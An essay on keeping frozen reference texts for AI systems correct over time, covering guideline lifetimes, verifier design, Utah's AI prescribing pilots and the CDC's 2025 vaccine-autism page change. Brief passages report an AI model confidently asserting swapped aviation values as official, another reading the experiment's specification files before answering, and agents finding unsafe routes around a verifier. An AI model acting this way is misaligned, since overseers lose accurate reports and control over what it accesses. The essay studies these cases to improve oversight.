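# Keeping a frozen specification correct as the world and knowledge change

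## What it means to bind an AI to a fixed reference

Many AI systems operate under a text that they must treat as true. A customer-service assistant answers only from its company's manual, a coding agent's work has to pass a fixed set of tests, and developers train chatbots on documents that describe how a chatbot should behave. Organisations do this because a fixed text makes a system more predictable and lets everyone check the system against it. But the text was correct, at best, on the day someone approved it. Laws change and new trial results come out, and the system keeps following the approved version until somebody with the authority to change it does so. Editors of clinical guidelines and technical standards have long done this kind of upkeep, but it is newer to the people who run AI systems. Neglect also does more harm in AI systems, because many of them cannot ignore an absurd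 rule as a doctor can.

Suppose a hospital keeps a few hundred statements, such as the invented rule *for adults, the dose of drug D is two tablets a day*, and requires its AI assistant to treat all of them as true. The collection is the *reference library*, and each statement in it is an *entry*. The *specification* states what the assistant's outputs must satisfy, such as "every recommended dose must match the dose in the library". The *verifier* checks each answer against the specification and accepts or rejects it. It may be a short program, another AI model or a pharmacist. The library is *frozen* if the hospital keeps it at one version until an authorised revision.

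The requirement, the verifier and the library can fail separately. "Match the library" may be a sensible requirement, and the verifier may apply it correctly, while the library has the wrong dose for drug D. This kind of failure is harder to catch because nothing inside the system detects it.

### Three ways of binding

One method restricts the sources a model may answer from. In its looser form, a search program finds passages relevant to the question in an approved library, and the model receives them with an instruction to answer from them alone. Google's NotebookLM works roughly like this on documents the user picks. The model still writes the sentences, though, and only its training and the instruction keep it from adding something it learned elsewhere.

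The stricter form of the same method replaces the passages with a closed list of options, so that the model can choose but cannot compose. Utah has one in operation. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health, a start-up, to write first prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and any medicine that does not go on the skin is a matter for Nolla's clinicians. (An earlier Utah pilot was narrower still: under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI renews prescriptions but may not issue new ones or change a treatment plan.)

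The legal side of the Nolla pilot is a good example of a frozen specification. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and allows Nolla to use the AI only as its approved proposal describes. The proposal can change only through a written amendment that all parties sign, so adding a newer cream to the list would presumably require one.

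ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a plan in which physician review becomes lighter at each stage. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. Moving to each new stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These reviews test the list as well as the AI, because a doctor who would no longer prescribe one of the creams will disagree with the AI about it. That check on the list weakens as the number of patients grows. Nolla's choice of acne helps, since entries should go out of date slowly in a field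 that the company calls "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence".

A second method lets the model write without constraints, then checks the result against encoded rules. For drug D, a programmer turns the entry into a condition that a program can test, such as *tablets per day = 2*. A verifier checks the assistant's answer against this condition. If the answer fails, the system blocks it, sends it back for another attempt or calls a human. AgentSpec implements this method for AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. Each of its rules specifies a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user.

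*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AgentSpec and similar systems and reports problems with both translating rules into formal language and enforcing them. On one benchmark, when language models translated requirements from ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept their meaning. A committee can therefore write a correct rule and still have an incorrect version enter the library. In one study of enforcement, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Each result comes from a single study, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so the numbers may be quite different for newer models.

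The third method puts the reference into training. The model answers many questions, a grader rewards each answer that matches an answer key (two tablets, in our case), and the training procedure makes rewarded answers more likely. Where no answer key exists, a conduct document can take its place. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts according to written principles, and a model's judgements under the same principles then supply the reward. This method is harder to keep up to date than the others. When the hospital edits a library or an encoded rule, the edit takes effect on the next question. Editing the document does not change a trained model, which keeps the old entry in its weights until someone trains it again.

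### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an ambitious plan for checking AI systems against a formal reference. The position paper argues that testing alone cannot give high assurance, because testers may fail to find the serious failures. It proposes a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

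The Drug D case shows why a world model is needed. The hospital's verifier can establish that an answer matches the library, but not that the patient will come to no harm, because harm depends on what two tablets do inside a body. Without a world model, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, and cannot prove anything about outcomes. For a medical diagnosis agent, one of the paper's examples, the world model would have to describe human physiology and pathology as well as the environmental factors that affect disease, which is a demanding requirement.

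The paper also ranks specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give. A conduct document that a black-box model interprets is at level 2, and a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as our dosing rule, is at level 3. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts.

Everything the verifier proves is conditional on the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to that model, then the AI will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

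The formula takes ε as given. If the world model is frozen, ε will tend to rise as the world moves away from the description, but the certificate will stay mathematically valid and show no sign of the change. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume the world will shift. They ask that people be able to audit or monitor the world model while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup behaviour if they don't. This works better for roads than for medicine, because a sensor can detect snow, but no sensor on the hospital's assistant will detect that a trial of drug D has just reported.

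They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They answer, in part, that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and explicit assumptions are easier to recheck than unstated ones, but somebody still has to recheck them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, funded research along these lines under the name Safeguarded AI. AI agents in general use do not yet have the guarantees the programme sought. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks, and identified specification as the bottleneck.

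*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, explains that most systems have no clean specification. Compilers and cryptographic libraries do, and engineers have verified some of them. Galois spent several years writing a formal specification of the PDF file format, but the result neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. The essay lists "stable under change" among the marks of a useful specification and predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, writing specifications will become the bottleneck in verification. A table of drug doses is not stable under change, so a proof about a dosing assistant that relies on it inherits any errors in its entries.

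### Four ways an entry can be wrong

Suppose the right dose for a patient is one tablet of drug D, but the library lists two. This mismatch could have arisen in several ways.

The entry may have been wrong when published, for example if the committee settled on one tablet and a typist entered two. The remedy is an erratum, a published correction of an error in the original text.

A fixed specification may become wrong because the world has changed. If it says to take two tablets and the manufacturer doubles the strength of each tablet, following it gives twice the intended dose, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drug. Software engineers see this problem constantly. When Galois staff point out that a client's system differs from its written specification, a common reply is "Yeah, we changed that 6 months ago".

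An entry may also become wrong because of new knowledge. Suppose a new trial finds that one tablet cures as many patients as the old dose and injures fewer kidneys. The committee that set the old dose was right on the evidence it had, and that is the sense of "right when published" that matters for upkeep, although one could argue that the dose had been wrong all along. An *outdated entry* is one that was right when published but that later events or new knowledge have made wrong.

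Finally, the system may apply a correct entry outside the conditions it was written for. For example, it may recommend two tablets, the right dose for adults with healthy kidneys, to a patient whose kidneys are failing. A programming experiment by Zietsman (2026) includes a function that swaps the fuel reserves for jet aircraft (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes), so each genuine figure is applied to the wrong kind of aircraft.

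The distinction matters because each fault has to be looked for in a different place. Comparing the library with the committee's minutes will reveal the typing error, but the new tablet appears in the manufacturer's notices and the new trial in the journals. No text about drug D will reveal the misapplied entry, so somebody has to look at the patients.

The effect on the verifier, however, is the same in all four cases.

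| | Entry is correct (two tablets is right) | Entry is wrong (one tablet is right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant answers "two tablets"** | Verifier accepts a good answer | Verifier accepts a bad answer |
| **Assistant answers "one tablet"** | Verifier rejects a bad answer | Verifier rejects a good answer |

The verifier behaves identically in both columns, so no one can tell from its log of acceptances and rejections which column the hospital is in. An assistant that scores 100% against the library may be giving every patient the wrong dose. If the library is wrong, using it in training does even more harm, because the grader penalises the model for correct answers until the model stops giving them.

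When a rule demands an exact match, a wrong entry makes the verifier both accept a wrong dose and reject the right one. A wrong ceiling causes only one of these errors. If the rule is "at most two tablets" and the true limit is one, the verifier wrongly accepts two tablets but still accepts one. If the ceiling is too low, the verifier rejects doses that are fine.

### For and against freezing

A capable model already knows a good deal of medicine, so a hospital might consider dropping the library and having one model check another. Zietsman, an independent researcher, tested a comparable approach on code. He planted one bug in each of five short functions, each violating a specialist convention, and had four AI models review every function five times without a specification. One convention was a diagnosis-coding rule that the code for an external cause of injury cannot be the principal diagnosis.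 All four models missed that violation in every run. In another function, which dealt with aviation, the bug swapped reserve values, and Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones. Tests that encoded the conventions caught all five bugs. The experiment is small and, as Zietsman admits, unfair to the models, because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were, but it shows that an external reference can catch errors that models miss without one.

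Freezing that reference makes it possible to hold someone to account. If a patient comes to harm, an investigator can open the version in force on that day and see whether the assistant followed it. An engineer who asks the assistant the same questions in March and in June can attribute any change in the answers to the model, because the library has not changed. A library that changes only with several signatures is also hard for an outsider or the AI to tamper with. During one of Zietsman's runs, Gemini opened the experiment's specification files on the local disk before answering, and Zietsman had to repeat the run in a sandbox. Gemini only read the files, but an agent with write permission could also have changed them.

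One argument against binding an assistant to a fixed reference is that it loses discretion. A doctor who has read the new trial can prescribe one tablet and note the reason in the record. The bound assistant has to recommend the two listed in its library, even if the trial was in its training data and it would have given the right answer without the library. Another is that an error in the reference repeats each time the entry is used. Suppose a thousand doctors each prescribe drug D from memory and 5% of them misremember the dose. Fifty patients get the wrong amount, and a pharmacist can compare their prescriptions with the other 950. If the doctors all rely on an assistant with a wrong entry, all thousand patients get the wrong amount and no prescription looks out of place.

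How much discretion to give a model depends on whether the model or the entry is more likely to be right when they disagree. When the entry is new, it is probably the entry, and Claude's confident defence of the wrong fuel reserves shows the risk of letting a model overrule one. The entry becomes less likely to be right as it ages, and medical guidance can go out of date within years. A sensible compromise is to let the system stop and hand the case to a person, but not substitute its own answer. Nolla does a version of this by passing patients who do not improve to its clinicians. But something has to trigger the handover, and a patient who receives two tablets of drug D under an outdated entry looks like a routine case until the side effects appear.

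## How fast a reference goes out of date

When to review a frozen reference library depends on how long its entries stay correct. Medicine has the best data on this. Since 2001, several teams have gone back to old clinical guidelines and worked out when each guideline, or each recommendation in it, went out of date. They borrowed their statistical methods, and some of their terms, from studies of patients with fatal diseases.

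### How researchers measure a lifetime

Researchers use *survival analysis*, following a group of entries from a starting date and recording when each one goes out of date by their chosen definition. The invented rule about drug D could count as out of date on the day a trial shows that one tablet is enough, on the day the committee decides to revise the dose, or on the day the revised dose appears. These dates can be years apart, so two careful studies of the same library could report very different lifetimes.

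Many entries are still valid when a study ends, so researchers know only that they lasted at least as long as they were observed. Statisticians call these entries *censored*. Leaving them out would make entries look shorter-lived than they are, because only those that had gone out of date would count. The *Kaplan–Meier curve* includes each entry for as long as it is under observation. Whenever an entry goes out of date, the researcher calculates what share of the entries then under observation remained valid, and multiplies the curve's previous value by that share.

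Suppose the hospital tracks ten entries. One goes out of date after 12 months, so the curve drops to 9/10, or 90%. At 18 months the hospital stops tracking two others, both still valid, which leaves seven. One of those seven goes out of date at 24 months, and the curve drops to 90% × 6/7, or 77%.

The *median lifetime* is the time at which the curve reaches 50%. A median of five years means that half the entries are outdated by year five, some of them within the first few months, so it would be a mistake to read the median as a shelf life. If the curve is still above 50% when the study ends, there is no median to report.

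### Whole guidelines and systematic reviews

Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) made the first estimate in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*. They checked 17 guidelines that a US government agency had published and that were still in circulation. They mailed a survey to the 170 members of the original guideline panels, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000, narrowing 6,994 titles to 173 articles and 159 newer guidelines on the same topics. Seven of the 17 guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the team could not reach a conclusion on the last. They found that 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years and that half were outdated after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6). They concluded that, as a general rule, guidelines should be reassessed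 every three years.

The survey and the search can each catch what the other misses. When a Spanish team later tried both on another set of guidelines, its experts suggested 49 relevant references, including 21 that the team's own very large search had missed, but the team still thought the survey had added little of use. In *Assessment of a Method To Detect Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen tested a surveillance system for reviews by comparing its predictions with what changed when the reviews were updated. Agreement on how urgently each review needed updating was 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

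Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) found a similar lifetime for its own guidelines. *Survival Analysis of the Life-Span of NICE Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2012) reported that about 86% were still up to date three years after publication and that the median lifetime was 60 months (51 to 69). The paper drew a different conclusion, though. If only 14% of guidelines need updating at a three-year review, most of those reviews are wasted effort, so it suggested longer intervals and a good way for outsiders to trigger an early review.

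Guidelines depend on systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question and go out of date about as quickly. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 of them. It counted a review as out of date when new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of an effect by at least half, or when a newer source described the treatment's benefits or harms in substantially different terms. The median time before a review went out of date was 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years of publication and 7% on the day they appeared. Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

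### Single recommendations

An AI system usually applies one entry at a time, so the lifetimes of single recommendations are more useful here than those of whole documents. The Spanish team sampled 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. It measured the time from the original literature search to the appearance of a *key reference*, meaning a study that could by itself trigger an update. Two clinicians and a methodologist judged each candidate reference. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that, for the same cohort, an exhaustive search of about four years of literature found 39,136 references. Only 69 were key, and they affected 25 recommendations.

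The share of recommendations still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. It never came near 50%, so the study has no median survival time. The yearly failure rate also fell, from 8% in the first year to about 7%, 5% and 4% of the remaining recommendations in the next three. Perhaps the fragile ones fail early, but only 25 failed in total, so I would not rely on the exact shape of the curve.

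Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive versions of 11 American cardiology guidelines. They took 619 recommendations from the strongest class, which covers treatments that *should* be given, and looked for each in the next version. The guideline committees had kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8% without a replacement. Recommendations with better evidence lasted longer. Committees kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on expert opinion.

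By contrast, the newest large study, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), found a median lifetime of 739 days across 1,182 recommendations in 26 "living" guidelines. NICE staff checked these guidelines against new evidence every week and could change one recommendation at a time. The median was 321 days for recommendations based on quantitative evidence and 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus.

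Subject matter explains part of the contradiction. Nearly all the recommendations with quantitative evidence concerned treatments, and drug recommendations had a median of only 335 days, while many of the consensus ones concerned the organisation of services. But the gap remains among treatments alone (205 days against 354). A better explanation is probably that new trials of COVID-19 drugs kept arriving, so a recommendation based on one month's trials could be outdated by the next month's. In cardiology, a question is often settled once several trials have answered it. The Spanish study fits this explanation, since the amount of new literature on a recommendation predicted whether it would need updating, but its grade did not.

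### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it followed | What counted as death | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekelle and colleagues | 17 US guidelines | Experts and new evidence call for an update | Half outdated at 5.8 years |
| Alderson and colleagues | NICE guidelines | The guideline needs updating | Median 5 years |
| *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* | 100 systematic reviews | New evidence changes a main finding | Median 5.5 years |
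| Spanish cohort | 113 recommendations | A study appears that could trigger an update | 18.7% outdated at 3 years |
| Neuman and colleagues | 619 cardiology recommendations | The next version weakens, reverses or omits it | 20% gone by the next version |
| McFarlane and colleagues | 1,182 COVID-19 recommendations | NICE publishes a change or withdraws it | Median 739 days |

The measured rate depends heavily on whether one counts whole guidelines or single recommendations. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations and raises the question of how many must be invalid before the whole document needs updating. At the Spanish rate, about seven of the 37 would be outdated after three years, and if they failed independently, the chance that all 37 were still valid would be practically zero. Yet NICE found 86% of its guidelines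 up to date at that age. The two figures come from different countries and methods, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that a guideline can be judged current while several of its recommendations are outdated. A guideline's current status is therefore weak assurance for a hospital that copies its recommendations into a library.

The measured rate depends even more on how a study defines "out of date". Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, looked at 474 conclusions about liver disease from articles published between 1945 and 1999, and found that 60% still held in 2000. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, gives their half-life as 45 years. Poynard's experts judged whether each conclusion was true, true but obsolete, or false, which is a far more forgiving test than whether it needs updating. McFarlane and colleagues used a much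 stricter test, counting advice as out of date even when an update only repaired a hyperlink, clarified the wording or added a new analysis that left the advice unchanged.

Neuman and colleagues measured durability by whether committees kept a recommendation, but a committee can keep one long after the reasons for it have weakened. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* describes an example. The advice to give beta-blockers to everyone after a heart attack came from trials that predate modern artery-opening procedures and high-dose statins. It stayed largely unchanged for decades while the treatment around it changed, so it would have counted as durable throughout that time. Guidelines have only recently begun to call the long-term benefit uncertain for patients whose hearts still pump well.

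Fields also move at different speeds. Apart from the cardiovascular and COVID-19 results, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews in heavily published areas have a median survival of just under three years. Its example is a review of animal models of nerve pain. A new search after three years found 11,000 publications to screen.

The last source of variation is how thoroughly people searched. A narrow search finds fewer outdated entries and finds them later, so entries seem to stay current for longer. Differences in judgement add noise. In the Spanish study, the clinicians and the methodologist agreed only slightly better than chance on which references were key (kappa of 0.1 to 0.2) and had to settle their differences in meetings. The 18.7% figure is therefore best read as about a fifth.

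### Outdated does not mean harmful

In all these studies, an outdated entry is one that needs updating, though following it may still help the patient. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) distinguish two grades of change in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*. A *potentially invalidating* change means that clinicians should stop acting on the review, for instance because good new evidence shows serious harm or a clearly better treatment. A *major* change does not overturn the conclusion but could affect some decisions. For example, a review becomes outdated in this weaker sense if a treatment it recommends for adults turns out to work in children too, but adults treated according to the old review are no worse off.

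Only a minority of changes seem to be serious reversals. New evidence changed the direction of one of the 113 Spanish recommendations, on drugs for depression. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which only 3% to 9% of updates to reviews by the international network Cochrane changed the results and conclusions. In cancer care, better entries often replace old ones that nobody has refuted. *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens* (Mohyuddin, Almasri and colleagues, 2024) traced 21 drug combinations that were added to the main US guideline for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, between 2000 and 2021. The guideline committee removed five, presumably because safer or more effective treatments had become available. All five had succeeded in their confirmatory trials. Two combinations that had failed such trials were still on the list.

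This is only partly reassuring for a frozen library. A patient may get the second-best cancer treatment because the library is old, even though the entry was never false. The few entries that become dangerous also look the same as the rest until someone checks them. Oerbekke, Elbers and colleagues (2024), in *Designing tailored maintenance strategies for systematic reviews and clinical practice guidelines*, suggest handling the problem as a doctor handles a disease: define what counts as outdated, test for it, grade its severity, and only then choose between updating, withdrawing and archiving. In an AI system, the severity grade could determine whether an entry stays in use while the committee works on it.

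### What the figures mean for a library

Suppose the hospital's library goes out of date at the same rate as the Spanish recommendations, and the hospital reviews every entry once every three years and corrects whatever it finds. No entries are outdated just after a review, 8.0% are after one year, 14.3% after two, and 18.7% just before the next review. The average is about 10.5%, so on a typical day roughly one entry in ten needs updating, and the verifier still enforces it.

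Many answers draw on several entries. To recommend drug D, the assistant might need the dose, the kidney threshold, two interactions with other drugs and a schedule of blood tests. If all five entries are three years old and go out of date independently, the chance that all of them are current is 0.813⁵, or about 36%, so the answer has about a 64% chance of using at least one outdated entry.

Entries do not go out of date independently, however. Those from one guideline share a literature search and a committee, and often the same trials. When a new drug replaces an old one, the entries on dose, interactions and blood tests can all become obsolete together. Neuman and colleagues found that the share of recommendations a committee kept ranged from 15.4% in one guideline to 94.1% in another, which is far too wide a range if recommendations go out of date independently and at a common rate.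 Among the COVID-19 guidelines, the same few lifetimes (739, 775, 781 and 795 days) recur across different categories, as one would expect if NICE withdrew recommendations in batches.

When outdated entries cluster in some guidelines, the risk changes even if the overall rate doesn't. If 60% of entries are outdated in a fifth of the hospital's guidelines and 8.4% in the rest, the overall rate is still 18.7%. An answer that takes five entries from a single guideline then has a 48% chance of using an outdated one, compared with 64% if outdated entries were spread evenly. But in the worst fifth, such an answer uses three outdated entries on average. These may agree with one another, so a pharmacist who compares them may not notice that they are outdated.

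With annual review, 8% of entries would be outdated just before each review, and about 4% on average. The chance that at least one of five one-year-old entries is outdated would be 34%, again assuming that entries go out of date independently. Annual review would require three times as many reviews.

Guidelines go out of date sooner after publication than the Spanish figures suggest, because those figures count from the literature search. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between the search and the guideline's publication, and 36 months between the search and the publication of the plain-language version for patients. A hospital's library is also a derived copy, so it can add a delay of its own. Even if the hospital copies a guideline on the day it appears, about one entry in seven may already be outdated, and a review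 three years later comes more than five years after the last search.

The other delay is between finding a problem and fixing it. NICE needed an average of 29 days for its COVID-19 recommendations, with staff and a panel standing by. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions in a sample of nine ordinary guidelines that NICE had updated, longer than the median lifetime. If a revision takes two years to write, an entry that fails at a random moment stays wrong for about three and a half years under three-yearly review and two and a half under annual review. Tripling the frequency of review therefore cuts that time by less than a third, unless the hospital can suspend an entry as soon as a reviewer doubts it.

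### Setting the review date

A single date for the whole library is simple, but it wastes work on durable entries and leaves fragile ones too long. Ling and Mi (2010), in *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, solved a similar problem for web servers, which keep copies of pages and must decide how often to fetch them again. Let *T* be the number of years between reviews, *R* the cost of reviewing one entry, *λ* the number of times per year that new evidence overtakes it, and *H* the cost of leaving it outdated for a year. The average yearly cost is then

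R/T + λHT/2

The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the cost of being out of date: new evidence arrives *λ* times a year, and each time the entry stays outdated for half an interval on average. Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second, and the total is lowest at

T = √(2R / λH)

The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that changes arrive at a constant average rate and that every review fully corrects the entry. But it can be used to estimate how much harm from an outdated entry a given review interval allows for. The Spanish team spent 1,171 hours on its four guidelines, or about five hours for each of their 249 recommendations, and its curve gives a *λ* of about 0.07. With those numbers, a three-year interval is optimal only if following an outdated entry for a year does no more harm than losing 16 hours of staff time. For a one-year interval,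 the limit is 143 hours. Even that seems too low for a drug dose that thousands of patients receive.

Because of the square root, an entry that decays four times as fast needs review only twice as often. Sharing out reviews in direct proportion to the rate of change, as many people would, can work badly. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of updates among files. In one comparison the proportional policy kept the files least fresh of all, behind even a policy that favoured the slowest-changing ones, because a fast-changing file soon goes stale again however often it is updated. When files changed slowly overall, the proportional policy came close to the best. Most medical entries change that slowly, but advice on drugs in a new epidemic does not. Such advice needs continuous surveillance or a human, and arguably does not belong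 in a frozen library at all.

For the remaining entries, the hospital can pick an interval for its most durable group and scale the others from it. Suppose it reviews entries that rest on several agreeing trials in a slow field every 24 months. Neuman and colleagues found that recommendations with weaker support had roughly three times the odds of being weakened or dropped, so their interval should be 24 months divided by √3, or about 14 months. For an active field, the hospital can use the 2.7-fold rate for cardiovascular reviews as an estimate.

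| | Several trials agree | One trial, observational data or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow field** | 24 months | 14 months |
| **Active field** | 15 months | 8 months |

These numbers are illustrative, and the COVID-19 results suggest that the columns shouldn't be trusted in fields where many new trials are still arriving. In those fields the hospital should go by the speed of the field instead, which it can estimate by counting new and registered trials. The right-hand column will also contain the most recommendations. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examined 76 cardiology guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that only 14.1% of recommendations were based on the highest level of evidence, while 46.0% were based on expert opinion.

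Each entry's review interval should start at the date of its literature search, so the hospital has to record that date for every entry. If an error in an entry would do four times the usual harm, its interval should be half as long. Entries from the same guideline often go out of date together, so when one is outdated, the others should be checked immediately. Reviewing them together also takes less work, since one search can cover them all.

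Publishers often miss the update dates they set. *A Systematic Review of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome* examined 22 guidelines for treating newborns in drug withdrawal and found that nine were out of date by their own criteria and seven gave no update date. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* quotes a commentary in which Shekelle argued that more money would not be enough and that guideline organisations also had to start treating maintaining old guidelines as an important goal. With an AI system, the hospital can enforce review dates more directly by storing one with each entry and programming the verifier to send a case to a pharmacist whenever the answer relies on an entry whose date has passed.

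## Fixing one version or following the latest

A hospital should stop trusting an entry at its review date, and it then needs a source for the replacement. Most hospitals copy their drug guidance from a publisher, such as a health agency or a medical society, and have to decide how closely to tie their library to the publisher's text. They can use a *pinned version*, one dated edition that the assistant keeps using even if the publisher issues a newer one. Or they can follow the publisher, so that every change reaches the assistant as soon as it appears.

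A pinned version goes out of date at the rates described above. A system that follows the latest version receives the publisher's corrections, but it also receives every bad revision and applies each one immediately to all patients. Until November 2025, the risk of a bad revision from a major public health agency seemed theoretical.

### How the law refers to outside texts

Legislators face the same choice whenever a law refers to someone else's standard. Lawyers call the reference *static* if it adopts one edition and *dynamic* if it follows the latest. The rules of the Office of the Federal Register, which approves each reference, allow US federal agencies to make only static ones in their regulations. An agency that wants to adopt a newer edition has to amend its own regulation.

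The usual defence of this rule starts with public participation. An agency that wants to change a legal duty normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments, but a dynamic reference would let a private committee change the duty by a vote. Such a reference would also give part of the government's power to people who do not answer to the public, and some state courts have struck down dynamic references for that reason. People also need to find out what the law required of them on a given day, which is also a reason to freeze the hospital's library.

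Fixing one version can leave outdated requirements in law. The federal workplace safety agency adopted a 1969 design standard for forklifts and was still only proposing to replace it in 2022. The agency does not penalise employers who depart from an old standard if they follow a newer one that protects workers at least as well. A verifier that requires an exact match cannot make that exception.

Congress can and does make dynamic references. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private insurers must cover the vaccines that a federal advisory committee currently recommends, but they get at least a year after a new recommendation before they must cover it. For breast cancer screening, Congress also excluded one revision by date. That revision, from November 2009, was a federal panel's decision to stop recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties.

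The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization include a good test for following the latest version, which is that a reference may be undated only if the writer can accept all future changes to the other document. By this test, the hospital can follow the latest version only if it would accept, unseen, anything its publisher might write about drug D.

### A revision that made a correct entry wrong

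The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a web page on autism and vaccines headed "Vaccines do not cause autism". Strong evidence supported that statement. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics citing more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

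The CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). The old page opened by stating that studies had shown no link, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. The same article reports that the new page opens with "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

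The CDC kept the old heading but added an asterisk. According to a note at the bottom, the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee, whose vote had helped Robert F. Kennedy Jr. become health secretary. A program that checked only the heading for changes would have detected only the asterisk. An AI system that retrieves short passages might find the heading without the note, or the new opening without the heading.

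CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in Kennedy's department devised the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Kennedy later told The New York Times that he had ordered it personally. Earlier changes had gone through specialists at two CDC centres. This time nobody consulted the agency's developmental disability group, according to KFF Health News. A department spokesman defended the new text as a "common-sense update", arguing that studies had not definitively ruled out an association and that health agencies had ignored research suggesting possible mechanisms.

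Autism researchers rejected this. Psychiatrist Eric Fombonne told The Transmitter that the page relied on fringe studies with poor methods and mischaracterised better ones. Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation told CBS News that no study can show that one thing does *not* cause another. The new text therefore sets a standard of proof that no research could meet, and by that standard the hospital could not state that drug D doesn't cause autism either.

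The new sentence was wrong when published, but not by accident, so the publisher had no reason to issue an erratum. It was still there when the study described below appeared in 2026. A library pinned the day before the change would have kept the correct entry, while a system that follows the latest version would have replaced it overnight with the wrong one, citing the country's main public health agency. The virologist Angela Rasmussen told KFF Health News that people would cite the page as evidence "even though it's completely invented".

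This isn't a reason for a hospital to stop using the CDC altogether. Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health, told The Transmitter that most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. The day after the change, CBS News found that other federal health pages on the subject still had their old text. A system that compared pages from the same publisher could have detected the contradiction.

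### What the new text did to readers

The psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the two versions in an experiment published in *Science* in 2026. LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports that the researchers assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old CDC statement, the new one, or neither. Participants then gave their views on vaccines, science and government.

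People who read the new version thought side effects more likely, worried more about vaccine safety and were less inclined to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and agreed more with typical arguments of science denial, such as unrealistic demands for evidence. The effect was similar whatever their politics, according to *Words matter* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

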